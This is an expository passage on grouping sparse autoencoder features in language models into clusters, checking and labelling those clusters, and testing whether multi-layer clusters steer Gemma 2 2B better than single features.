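Their explanation is that a small dictionary has to combine coarse features. It might represent a red circle with one feature for "red" and another for "circle", which fire together. A larger dictionary has room for a "red circle" feature that fires alone. On this account, some clusters result from a shortage of features and are weak evidence of how the model itself divides up concepts. Clusters for ambiguous words might behave differently, because a larger dictionary could give more of a word's possible meanings their own features, and several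 of these may still need to be active at once.

Part of the shrinkage could come from the pruning rule. The limit of 200 features per group is over a quarter of the smallest dictionary but only 0.4% of the largest, so groups can take up a much larger share of a small SAE. However, Clarke and colleagues also compared how often features fired together with how often they would if they were independent, which doesn't involve pruning. At every width, some pairs fired together more often than expected and many less often. The pairs that fired together more than expected became rarer as width grew, which supports the view that the trend is real.

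### Choosing and checking groups

*K-means* requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance, which pruning a graph does not. It places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. To apply it to features, the researcher must first represent each feature as a point, for example as a list of its average activations on different kinds of text.

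As a simple example, k-means can group four features by the share of each feature's firings that fall in computer code: 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.90. With k = 2 and starting centres at 0.05 and 0.10, the first round puts 0.05 alone and the other three together. The centres move to 0.05 and 0.62, so in the next round the feature at 0.10 joins the one at 0.05, and the final groups are two pairs. K-means would have returned two groups even if the four numbers had been evenly spread, so the result alone does not show that the groups are real.

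The *silhouette score* is a common check on a clustering. For each point, a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b). It is close to 1 when a point fits its own cluster much better than any other, about 0 on the border between two clusters, and negative when the point probably belongs elsewhere. The feature at 0.10 has a = 0.05 and b = 0.775, which gives 0.94. The average over all four features is also 0.94. Splitting the upper pair to make three clusters lowers the average to 0.47, because a point alone in its cluster scores zero by convention, so k = 2 is the better choice by this measure. A high score means only that the groups are compact and well separated in the chosen description. If features are described by how often they fire on code, the groups will differ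 in that frequency, regardless of what else their members do.

Another check applies PCA to the activations of a single cluster and measures the share of their total variance that lies along the first principal component. If five features always rise and fall in proportion, the share is 100%, and one number per token describes the whole cluster. If the five vary independently and by the same amount, the share is about 20%. A share of 50% is therefore strong evidence of common variation in a cluster of 50 features, but it is no evidence in a cluster of two, where the share cannot be lower.

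The share can be high even when the features do not fire together. Suppose one feature has activations 4, 0, 4, 0 on four tokens and another has 0, 4, 0, 4. They never fire on the same token, but all the variance lies along one direction because one falls whenever the other rises. Their weights in the component have opposite signs, which distinguishes this case from co-activation. A single feature with much larger activations than the rest can also dominate the first component. Rescaling each feature to the same variance prevents this.

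### Grouping by decoder direction

Co-activation compares when features fire, but features can also be compared by their decoder directions, which requires only the SAE's weights and no text. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two directions. In the toy SAE with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity is 0 between d₁ and d₂ and 0.8 between d₂ and d₃.

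*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post signed "Team Steer", applies this idea to GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The HDBSCAN algorithm finds regions where points lie close together and labels all other points as noise. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, it found a cluster of 17 features for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Features for "northern" and "southern" cannot fire on the same token, but their decoder directions are similar. In layer 5, HDBSCAN grouped features for the days of the week with one for "yesterday".

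HDBSCAN left most features unclustered. It classed over 90% of Gemma's features as noise in every layer, and it assigned at most about 35% of the features in any GPT-2 layer to clusters. Team Steer chose its examples from the clustered features, so the post, like the work of Clarke and colleagues, gives no success rate. K-means assigns every feature to a group, but Team Steer got mixed results with it.

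Li and colleagues tested how far the two ways of grouping agree. They used a layer-12 SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features, and treated two features as co-active if both fired anywhere in the same 256-token block. They counted co-activations in up to four blocks from each of 50,000 documents. Then they applied *spectral clustering*, which uses a table of pairwise similarities to place strongly linked features near one another in a low-dimensional space, and divides that space into a chosen number of groups.

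With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into a group for short texts and dialogue and a group for scientific papers. All five co-activation measures recovered the group for code and mathematics.

Li and colleagues then made a second set of groups from the cosine similarities and compared the two sets using *adjusted mutual information*, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its decoder direction, and tested it on features held out of training. Groups based on phi matched the directions best. Their agreement with the cosine-based groups was 954 standard deviations higher than that of randomly shuffled groups, and the classifier did better than one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

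These numbers rule out coincidence, but they do not measure how closely the groupings match. With 16,000 features in two equal groups, random assignment would agree with the true groups 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. An agreement of 54% would therefore be ten standard deviations above chance, even with nearly half the features in the wrong group. Li and colleagues also limit the claim to groups at a coarse enough scale. Two or three groups that divide all the features by type of text are far coarser than a cluster of eight features for days of the week. The agreement supports a broad relation between when features fire and which directions they point in, but it does not show that the two methods would find the same small clusters.

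### Related features that never fire together

Counting co-activation on single tokens misses features that replace one another, such as the two Gemma features for "L" and "l" or the pairs that absorption creates, because these features never fire on the same token.

Such pairs will not show a clearly negative correlation. If two unrelated features each fire on 50 of 10,000 tokens, they will fire together on only 0.25 tokens on average. A count of zero is therefore expected even for unrelated features, and it gives a phi of about −0.005. Only a much larger sample could show that two features fire together less often than chance.

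Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in layer 0 of Gemma that covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". To find out why, they trained a linear classifier to recognise all ten words from the model's activations and looked for features that point in the same direction as the classifier. The closest match was a feature for "one" outside the cluster. It rarely fired with any of the other number features, so the clustering rule had worked as intended in leaving it out. They suspect that absorption is why it rarely fired with the others. In GPT-2 Small, a cluster for the months similarly lacks May, although the SAE has a feature for it.

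A hub can connect features that never share a token, as it did for the days of the week, but the dictionary may not contain such a hub. Comparing decoder directions does not require one and can recover features like the "one" feature, though HDBSCAN's high noise rate suggests that this method will leave out many others.

### Unrelated features that fire together

Special tokens cause the opposite error. Suppose the sample of 10,000 tokens is split into 78 passages, each opening with the same marker token. Two features both fire on all 78 markers, and each also fires on 20 other tokens, which are different for each feature. Their Jaccard similarity is 78/(98 + 98 − 78) = 0.66, higher than that of A and B. Without the markers, it is zero. Clarke and colleagues therefore had to exclude special tokens in Gemma. The GPT-2 SAEs did not have this problem because the marker had been removed before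 their training.

Excluding special tokens is not always enough. Some tokens carry *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that these cause 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested to lie along a single direction. The paper's SAEs allow 64 active features per token, and in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 features active on a massive-activation token point partly along that direction. Several features add up to reconstruct it, while their components in other directions cancel out.

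Features that jointly rebuild one direction on the same tokens should have strong co-activation links, so a clustering method based on joint firings would probably put many of them in one group, though the work did not cluster them. Such a group would be a poor guide to the model's concepts, because SAEs trained from different random starting points rebuild the direction with different features. In Llama 3.1 8B, 62 of these features fire almost only on the opening marker, and 3% of them had a close match in a second training run.

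Leaving out the first position cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remains 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A more general precaution is to exclude features whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. In nine of the models, this removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. This also matters for PCA, because a cluster of the excluded features could have nearly all its variance on one component without having any theme.

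Counting over longer passages adds a third source of false links, a shared topic. Features for closing brackets and for the word "return" both fire in code, so they will often be active in the same 256-token block even if they contribute to different predictions. Long blocks also make sparse features look dense. A feature that fires on a random 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 92% of blocks, and one that fires on 0.1% will do so in 23%. Real firings tend to bunch together, which lowers these numbers, but common features will still overlap in many blocks.

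Choosing the length of the window is therefore a trade-off. Token-level counts separate features that replace one another, while block-level counts can group them together but also include every other feature that fires in the same kind of text. Each of the three groups found by Li and colleagues is best understood as a set of features that fire in the same type of text. The counts don't show that the model uses the features in a group for a common purpose.

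### How stable is a set of active features?

A cluster summarises which features fire together across many texts, but any test of it uses particular prompts. Some of its features may be inactive on those prompts, and a small change in wording may change which ones are active.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, measured how a noun's active features change when adjectives are added. If adjectives only added features, "yellow shovel" would keep all those active for "shovel" and gain some for yellow. The researchers built 200 sequences in which a noun gained up to five suitable adjectives inside the frame "This is a …". At each step they compared the features active on the noun with those active when it stood alone. For example, if "shovel" activated 80 features and 24 of them were no longer active once "yellow" was added, the loss would be 30%.

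The loss was typically 20% to 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives, and often with depth in the model. The pattern held broadly across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Some SAEs allow only a fixed number of active features, so any new one must displace another, and the loss is partly a result of this design. But the SAEs for Gemma and Mistral have no such limit.

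Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known directions together. When the SAE was wide enough, the features active for two concepts at once were nearly the same as the combined set of features active for each concept alone. Encoding a sum with an SAE therefore doesn't inevitably cause the loss seen in real models.

In the smallest Gemma model, roughly 60% of the features lost in the middle layers could be detected in an earlier layer on the same prompt. About 80% of those had an encoder value near zero on the noun, whereas a strongly negative value would have suggested active suppression. Bolik and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, so some of the loss may come from weak features that fell below the cutoff. Absorption could explain another part, but the Gemma 3 SAEs are designed to reduce absorption and still showed similar losses.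 Adding an adjective also moves the noun later in the sentence, which may itself change some features.

Overlap between sets of active features was also a weak guide to human categories. Bolik and colleagues grouped words by the Jaccard similarity of these sets, then compared the groups with categories people use, such as birds. In the smallest Gemma model, the best layer reached an adjusted mutual information of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for cosine similarity between the model's unprocessed activations. Within a category, the overlap was almost unrelated to people's judgments of how typical each item was, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

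A cluster found over thousands of texts can have different active members on two nearly identical prompts. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, so ablating the cluster may change different features on each prompt. A test on a single wording can therefore miss part of the cluster's effect or exaggerate it. Repeating the test on several paraphrases, and recording which members were active each time, would show how much the result depends on the wording.

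## How does a cluster get a thematic label, and how is the label tested?

A clustering method returns lists of feature numbers. To label a list "days of the week" or "Stoic doctrine", researchers have to work out what its features have in common. They have used four kinds of evidence: the passages on which the whole cluster fires, the labels its features already have, the pooled examples of its features, and how ablating the cluster changes the model's output. Different kinds of evidence can suggest different labels for the same cluster, and a plausible label can still be wrong.

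### Reading the passages on which a cluster fires

The most direct way to label a cluster is to treat it as one large feature. The researcher scores every passage by how strongly the cluster fires on it, reads the highest-scoring passages, and writes down their common theme. As with PCA, one feature with much larger activations than the rest can dominate the score, so the researcher should rescale the features first or instead count how many are active.

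In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell studied a version of Llama 3.2 fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and modern commentary about him, and named clusters of features by the passages that activated them most strongly. K-means sorted 211 features from layer 16 into five clusters, based on 779 passages. The largest cluster has 81 features and fires on passages about death and accepting impermanence. Three others fire on passages about practical ethics and exemplary figures such as Cato (59 features), cosmology and government (52), and core Stoic doctrine, such as the claim that virtue is the only good (11). Blackwell gives no theme for the fifth cluster, which has eight features.

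Starting from passages was reasonable because an attempt to read such features one by one from the tokens they promote produced only incoherent fragments, as Blackwell reports in *Inside a Fine-Tuned Language Model*. But the passages are hard to interpret too, because nearly all of the corpus concerns Stoic philosophy and almost any selection would suggest a Stoic theme. The clusters are also poorly separated, with an average silhouette score of 0.098, and Blackwell's evidence for their coherence is the descriptions themselves.

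### Summarising the labels of the members

If every feature already has a label, summarising the labels takes less work than reading more passages. A language model can write the summary. Hussein and colleagues used a language model to name the clusters in their map of 16,384 Gemma features, but they do not say what material they gave it.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, weighted keywords instead. Their software lets people explore SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, using short descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote. It converts each description into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, compresses these lists to two dimensions, and merges nearby points until 90, 30 or 10 clusters remain. It then treats all the descriptions in a cluster as one document and scores each word by *c-TF-IDF* (class-based term frequency–inverse document frequency):

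score = (uses of the word in the cluster / all words in the cluster) × log(number of clusters / number of clusters containing the word)

After removing uninformative words, the software uses the five highest-scoring words as the label.

Suppose there are 90 clusters, and the descriptions in one of them contain 1,000 words. "References" appears 80 times, but it also appears in every other cluster, so its score is 0.08·ln(90/90) = 0. "Plants" appears 30 times and is found in six clusters, so it scores 0.03·ln(90/6) = 0.081. "Pepper" appears five times and only in this cluster, so it scores 0.005·ln(90) = 0.022. "Plants" therefore ranks first. The logarithm removes stock phrases that fill automatic descriptions, but it can remove too much. With only ten clusters, each holds about 1,600 descriptions on average, and a common word such as "food" may occur at least once in all of them. It would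 then score zero even in the cluster where it is most frequent.

Since the software also forms its clusters from the descriptions, the descriptions within a cluster will be similar, but this similarity is not evidence that the features fire together. In one example, a user found a superhero feature in a cluster labelled "individuals" and searched for other features that fire on "Superman" and "Batman". Three of the features found were in clusters labelled "technical", "medical" and "scientific". The user inspected one and found that the passages that activated it most strongly covered unrelated subjects, so its description had probably been inaccurate from the start.

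Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found that such descriptions can be unreliable. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each preceded by three solved examples, and grouped features in neighbouring layers if their activations rose and fell together across the prompt's tokens. On each prompt, two or three clusters typically had a much larger effect than the rest when ablated. To find out which of these represented the country and which the request for a capital, the researchers looked up the descriptions of the clusters' features on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features.

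For most clusters from the country prompts, the descriptions had a coherent theme. But none of the clusters from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, so a keyword search for "Spain" would have missed the clusters that mattered. Some clusters for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some clusters for the target languages in translation prompts had descriptions about programming. Deng and colleagues take these mismatches as a sign that the features respond to several unrelated things. An inaccurate description of a coherent feature would produce the same mismatch, as happened with the "coff" feature, whose label was about coffee.

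### Pooling the members' examples

A language model can also label a cluster from its members' pooled strongest examples, without using their existing labels. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* tried this with GPT-4o mini on clusters built from decoder directions. When GPT-4o mini separately labelled the 11 features of one cluster in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, six labels mentioned cooking or baking, two were about punctuation or special characters, and the other three were about numbers, spatial relationships and improvements to a space. When given the pooled examples, it described the cluster as responding to culinary processes and ingredients.

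Pooling may have recovered a theme that five of the labels did not capture. For example, a feature labelled "punctuation" might fire mainly on commas in lists of ingredients. Alternatively, the six cooking features may have supplied so many recipes that the pooled label reflects them and not the other five. Testing the cooking label on each of those five features separately could distinguish the two explanations.

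A label can also be too broad. The 17 features in the post's cluster for compass directions fire on words such as "northern" and "West", but GPT-4o mini labelled the pooled examples "references to regions or areas in a document". The post presents this as a success, but the label omits compass directions, the one thing all 17 features share, and implies that the cluster will also fire on "province" and "district".

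Better instructions can discourage labels like this. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which deals with single features, tells its judge to be wary of labels such as "things" or "terms" and not to reward a label that describes only the topic of the whole sentence. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) clusters texts, not features, but its approach would also work for features. The labelling model sees several clusters at once, with the most distinctive features and most typical texts of each. It must give every cluster a different label, and it may answer "UNCLEAR". If the compass cluster appeared next to one for countries and one for cities, "regions" would no longer be specific enough. But if two clusters really had the same theme, the model would have to invent a distinction.

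### Naming a cluster by what its removal changes

After the trouble with descriptions, Deng and colleagues named the country clusters by their effects. They ablated one cluster at a time and looked at the most likely next tokens:

| Capital requested | Nothing ablated | Country cluster ablated | Capital cluster ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
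| Nigeria | Abuja 85% | New 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3%, Kathmandu 6.0% | Lagos 17%, the 12%, Nigeria 7.1% |

A cluster's label names the part of the answer that disappears when the cluster is removed. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of China. If the model still names capitals, but of the wrong countries, the removed cluster carried information about the country. If it still produces words related to China but no longer gives the capital, the cluster carried the request for a capital.

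The model's output after ablation can also show that a label needs adjusting. When the China cluster was ablated, the five most likely tokens were all European capitals, which suggests the cluster might also carry information about East Asia. But other results count against a much broader label, because the model still answered correctly about other countries and facts when the clusters for one country and fact were ablated.

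The method worked less well for the other two tasks, translating words and transforming verbs. No single cluster changed the answer as clearly, and Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because these tasks combine information in more complex ways. They therefore merged several clusters that had large effects and seemed relevant. When they ablated the merged cluster for "love", the Spanish word "amor" was no longer among the model's five most likely answers, but the model still offered Spanish words such as "El" and "La". When they ablated the merged cluster for Spanish, the model repeated "Love".

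These outputs are weaker evidence for the labels than they seem, because the researchers chose the clusters by their effects on the output. They also chose the country clusters that produced the clearest changes of the expected kind. New prompts are a fairer test, and at least one label did badly on them. When Deng and colleagues asked the model for the past tense of "break" or "hide", ablated that verb's clusters and amplified those for "sink", it answered "sought" and "slid". The "sink" clusters may represent words that begin with "s".

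A change in the output can also make a label more precise. When asked for the first letter of "break", the model normally gives "B" a probability of 62%. Ablating the first-letter cluster changes its top answers to "K" at 30% and "E" at 14%. Both letters are in the word, so the cluster seems to help the model choose the first letter, while something else makes it answer with a letter.

Naming a cluster by ablation works only if removing the cluster has a measurable effect. The resulting label describes the cluster's role in the output, which may not match the text that activates the cluster, so a cluster may need a separate label for each.

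### Why almost any group of passages has a theme

Someone looking for a common theme in ten passages can choose from so many themes that one may fit most of the passages by chance. Suppose there are 500 possible themes, each of which independently fits 20% of the passages in a corpus. The chance that a particular theme fits at least seven of ten randomly chosen passages is less than 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of the 500 does is 35%. If the reader accepts a theme that fits only six, that chance rises to 96%. A language model asked for a label can also choose from many themes, and it will usually produce a label unless its instructions allow it to decline.

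Blackwell's second experiment shows how easy it is to explain a grouping after the fact. Blackwell fine-tuned the same model on 1,200 synthetic advertising passages in 12 styles. One cluster of 134 features responded to Southern hospitality, American heritage brands, Hollywood glamour, suburban dads and wellness, and Blackwell called these styles warm and narrative. Another cluster, of 107 features, also responded to Hollywood glamour, along with luxury goods, legal boilerplate, mid-century design and fitness. Blackwell labelled this cluster "formal and structured", and explained that fitness advertising fits because it is written in authoritative declarative sentences.

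This may be right, but if fitness had been in the warm cluster, its encouraging tone would have explained that too. Hollywood fits both descriptions. A third cluster grouped technology start-ups with children's products, which Blackwell attributes to their short sentences, lists and direct address to the reader. That explanation can at least be tested, and Blackwell proposes choosing other styles that differ in meaning but have similar syntax to see whether they also cluster together.

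### Predicting where the cluster will fire

Detection, in which a model uses a label to predict which new passages activate a feature, can also test the label of a cluster. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a small version of this test on single features. Their SAEs took numerical summaries of research abstracts as input. GPT-4o wrote a label for a feature from the five abstracts that activated the feature most strongly and some that did not activate it. GPT-4o mini then used the label to judge six other abstracts, three that activated the feature and three that did not, giving each a confidence from −1 (certainly inactive) to +1 (certainly active). The median correlation between confidence and actual activity was 0.65–0.71 for computer science and 0.85–0.98 for astronomy, depending on the SAE.

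Six abstracts are enough to compare whole dictionaries but too few to judge one label, because a useless label has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three active abstracts above all three inactive ones. In the smallest of the main SAEs, which has 3,072 features, about 150 labels would pass by luck even if all of them were useless. A researcher with only a handful of clusters can test each one on hundreds of passages.

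Applying this to a cluster requires a rule for when the whole cluster counts as active. If at least half the members must fire, the compass cluster would rarely or never count as active on a single word, since no direction has more than five of the 17 features. Requiring only one member to fire would suit that cluster, but would make a cluster of 100 features active almost everywhere. The researcher should fix the rule before looking at the scores, because otherwise the choice of rule becomes another way to make the label fit.

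The inactive passages matter just as much. Passages about provinces and districts that contain no compass words would expose the error in "regions or areas". Random text would not, because most of it mentions neither regions nor compass directions. *ConceptViz* helps to find such cases with a display that ranks passages both by how strongly they activate a feature and by how closely their meaning matches the feature's description. A passage that ranks high on one and low on the other is worth checking. One feature, described as being about plants and plant-related topics, fired strongly on a passage about a plant in the sense of a factory. Li, Wen and colleagues infer that it mainly responds to the word "plant" while associating it with botany. The same comparison would work for a cluster's label.

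A label can be wrong in two ways, which *recall* and *precision* measure separately. Recall is the share of passages with the labelled theme that make the cluster fire, and precision is the share of passages making the cluster fire that have the theme. Among the features active only in the fine-tuned advertising model, Blackwell found a cluster of eight that fired on all 100 passages of children's copy, as well as seven passages in the Southern style and six for technology start-ups. The label "children's copy" therefore has a recall of 100% and a precision of 100/(100 + 7 + 6), or about 88%.

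Testing a label requires both recall and precision. Another of Blackwell's clusters fired on all 100 passages of legal boilerplate, so its recall was 100%. A cluster that fired on all 1,200 passages in the corpus would have the same recall, but its precision for legal text would be only 8.3%.

Chance cannot explain the result for children's copy, but the label might still be wrong. The children's passages contain emoji, rhymes and magical language, and a cluster that responded to any of these could have produced similar counts. Testing the cluster on bank advertisements with emoji and toy advertisements without them would distinguish between these possibilities. Reading the 13 errors could also help, since they may share whatever the cluster actually responds to.

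Precision also depends on how common the theme is. Children's copy makes up one passage in 12 of this corpus, and the cluster fired on 13 of the other 1,100 passages, or 1.2%. If only one passage in 1,000 were children's copy and the error rate stayed the same, then among 100,000 passages the cluster would fire on all 100 with the theme and about 1,180 without it, and its precision would fall to about 8%. Precision of 88% on a balanced test set therefore does not mean that the cluster would reliably detect the theme in ordinary text.

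### Decoys and blind relabelling

A *decoy* is a group with no real theme that goes through the same procedure as a real cluster. One experiment used decoys to test groups of activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. K-means first divided the activations into 64 clusters, and further splits produced 2,048. In each trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash received 20 passages from one cluster and 20 decoy passages, each from a different cluster, and had to identify the real set. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each cluster groups tokens at which the model's internal vectors are similar, rather than SAE features that fire together, so the result does not show that co-activating features share a theme.

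The same judge identified the real set only about 79% of the time when the passages came from single SAE features, but the comparison was unfair. With 64 clusters, each cluster's 20 passages were the best of about 161,000 candidates. An SAE feature had about 39 candidates on average, so its 20 passages included many on which it fired weakly. The decoys may also have been easy to spot, because several of the clusters consist of uses of the word "in", and a judge could recognise such a set from the repeated word without understanding any broader theme.

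A suitable decoy for a cluster of SAE features is a random set of features that matches it in number, density and activation strength. The labeller should see the top passages of real and decoy clusters in mixed order, without knowing which is which, and the same prediction test should be applied to every label. If decoy labels predict new passages as well as real ones do, the themes come from the labeller's ability to find patterns and not from the clustering. Allowing the labeller to answer "UNCLEAR" adds a second check. If it still finds a theme in every decoy, finding one in a real cluster is little evidence that the cluster has a theme.

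*Blind relabelling* tests whether a cluster's theme depends on who labels it. A second person or model, who knows neither the first label nor the hypothesis, labels the cluster from a fresh set of passages. Two labels can agree in meaning but differ in wording, so a matching task is easier to score. For the four Stoic clusters to which Blackwell gave a theme, the second reader could try to match the four labels to four unlabelled sets of passages. Random guessing would match one pair correctly on average, and all four with a probability of 1 in 24. Because all the passages would come from the same corpus, the reader would have to distinguish themes within Stoicism, such as death and practical ethics.

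## Do clusters that span several layers steer a model better than the best single feature?

Deng and colleagues linked features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared the resulting clusters with single features. They used each to make the model answer a different question from the one in the prompt. On facts about countries, steering with whole clusters succeeded in 90–96% of cases, and steering with the most influential single features succeeded in 75–83%. However, the clusters had other advantages in this comparison besides the way they group features.

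### Building clusters from one prompt

Every prompt combines a *concept*, such as China, with a *relation*, such as capital city. In the first of three tasks, Gemma has to name the capital, currency or main language of each of 10 countries. In the second, it has to translate 11 English words into Spanish, French or German. In the third, it has to give a synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter for each of 8 verbs. Gemma answers all of these correctly without intervention. Deng and colleagues dropped several other tasks, including Spanish verb conjugation and facts about Nobel Prize winners, because the model made too many mistakes on them.

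The clustering works as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the activations of the 16,384 SAE features in each of its 26 layers.
2. In each layer, keep the features that are among the five most active on at least one token.
3. Link a feature to one in the next layer if the correlation between their activations, taken across the tokens of the prompt, exceeds 0.9.
4. Remove features with a density above 0.01, and any feature left without a link.
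5. Treat each connected group of features as a cluster.

The prompt about China's capital is about 32 tokens long. It gives solved examples for Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". Two features that fire only on "China" have a correlation of 1, however strongly each one fires. If one of them also fires equally strongly on "Peru", the correlation drops to 0.70 and the rule does not link them. The threshold therefore separates features specific to China from features for countries in general, but not from features for words that begin with "Ch", which in this prompt would also fire only on "China". Counting co-activation over a large sample of text, as Clarke and colleagues did, would usually separate such a pair.

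The second step also has a drawback. It would discard a feature that has a large effect on the answer but is not among the most active, such as the Los Angeles Lakers feature in Claude.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work that covers only country facts, reports about 70 clusters per prompt. The researchers hand-picked the few whose ablation changed the answer most clearly.

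The clusters Deng and colleagues chose were often stable across prompts. For example, the prompts about China's capital and China's currency produced the same China cluster. For countries and translations, they kept only the features that a concept's clusters shared across all its prompts, and they did the same for relations. For verbs, they used a separate cluster for each combination of verb and relation because this steered the model better. Cluster sizes vary widely. The Spanish cluster has about ten features, all in the last seven layers, and the "love" cluster has more than 40, spread over nearly the whole model.

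### From Beijing to Abuja

Deng and colleagues tested the clusters by asking the model for the same facts in a new format, a direct question with no solved examples. This helps detect clusters that work only with the wording used to find them.

To make the model answer a question about China's capital as if it were about Nigeria, the researchers set every feature in the China cluster to zero. They then raise each feature in the Nigeria cluster by a fixed fraction of its highest recorded activation. With a fraction of 0.1, a feature that had peaked at 50 gains 5. They can replace the relation in the same way, or the concept and the relation together. The table shows the results for the question about China's capital.

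| Ablated | Amplified | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| China | Nigeria | Abuja 87%, Nigeria 4.6%, Lagos 3.9% |
| Capital | Currency | Yuan 13%, yuan 11%, RMB 11% |
| Capital | Language | Mandarin 35%, Chinese 28%, English 20% |
| China, capital | Nigeria, currency | Nigeria 43%, Naira 30%, naira 8.9% |
| China, capital | Nigeria, language | English 75%, Yoruba 4.0%, Igbo 3.6% |

The first row is stronger evidence than an ablation alone, because almost any large disturbance might stop the model from answering "Beijing", but few would make it name the capital of one particular country. The clusters for China and Nigeria must therefore carry information about those countries that the model can combine with the rest of the question.

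The fourth row is a less clear success because the most likely token names the country instead of its currency. It can still count as a success, because Deng and colleagues let the model write up to five tokens and generally accept any output that contains a correct answer. For example, when they steered from China's language to Nigeria's capital, "Lagos" had a probability of 73% and "Abuja" 23%, and the full output named both cities. They must have counted this output as correct, since they report a success rate of 100% for Nigeria's capital.

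### Success rates on the three tasks

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, steering to a new country worked every time for eight of the ten countries and 78% of the time for Poland and Spain. In 12 of the 270 cases, steering did not need to change the model's answer, because Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States share English as the expected answer, and France, Germany and Spain share the euro.

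Both versions of the paper by Deng and colleagues report an overall average of 90%, but the results for some countries differ widely. When both country and relation were changed, the 2025 version reports that steering towards Japan's currency worked 72% of the time and towards Russia's 11%. The other version, which used the same model and steering strengths, reports 22% for Japan and 50% for Russia.

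In the translation task, languages were easier to replace than words. The words "fish" and "here" were the hardest to steer towards, at 47% each. Some failures suggest that the ablation was incomplete. When Deng and colleagues ablated "fish" and amplified "here", the model produced the Spanish and German words for "sea". When they amplified "run" instead, the Spanish answer was a word for "river". Features related to water had apparently stayed active and mixed with the new word. These examples are anecdotal, but they are consistent with the fish cluster covering only part of the concept.

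Steering mostly failed at verb transformation. Steering towards a new relation never produced a synonym, an antonym or a past tense, even though the scoring accepted loose answers, such as "disarray" as an antonym of "possess". It worked 31% of the time for capitalisation and 81% for first letters. Tuning the steering strength separately for each relation raised these rates to 50% and 87.5%, and the past tense to 3.1%, but left synonyms and antonyms at zero.

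Deng and colleagues suggest that a cluster works mainly by making certain tokens more likely. A country, a word or a target language favours particular tokens, whereas almost any word can be an antonym of something. Earlier research they cite represented antonyms and past tenses well using attention head outputs, so the model may handle these relations in a part their clusters do not capture. The capitalisation cluster seems to control style. When they steered towards capitalisation from the past tense, the model wrote "The Past Tense Of The Word" instead of capitalising the verb.

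The good result for first letters may not show that the model combined separate clusters for the verb and the relation. When both verb and relation were new, the average success rate was 19%, and about four-fifths of the successes were first letters. The rate was still 16% when the new verb's cluster was not amplified, whereas the same omission in the translation task reduced success to 1%. A likely explanation is that the first-letter cluster taken from a prompt about "break" already contains features for the letter B.

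### Where the clusters lie

Clusters for concepts start in the early layers. Eight of the ten country clusters and all the clusters for words and verbs begin in the first layer. The China cluster spans almost all the layers, while the Nigeria cluster is concentrated in the early and middle ones. Clusters for relations lie later, most of them within the last quarter to half of the layers.

Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents concrete things first and abstract relations later. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The token "China" identifies the country by itself, so a feature in the first layer can recognise it. The model has to work out the relation from several tokens, which takes more layers.

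They also ablated the features in each cluster one by one. In the clusters for China and Nigeria, the effects of single features ranged from a KL divergence of about 0.0001 to about 1. Many features in a large cluster thus do very little alone. In the 2025 version, all three relation clusters had stronger features in later layers, but in the larger set of tasks, the clusters for translation languages and capitalisation showed the opposite trend.

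### Whole clusters against single features

For the comparison, Deng and colleagues represented each country and each relation by the single feature whose ablation caused the largest KL divergence. They repeated the steering experiments with these features instead of the clusters, on country facts only. The number of countries and relations determines the number of cases in the table.

| What changes | Cases | Whole clusters | Single features |
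|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 270 | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 60 | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 540 | 90% | 75% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts across populations of features, and that their method succeeds largely because it finds and manipulates whole groups. Clusters failed much less often than single features, on about 4% of the country changes compared with 17%. But one feature per country was enough in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with a strongly distributed representation.

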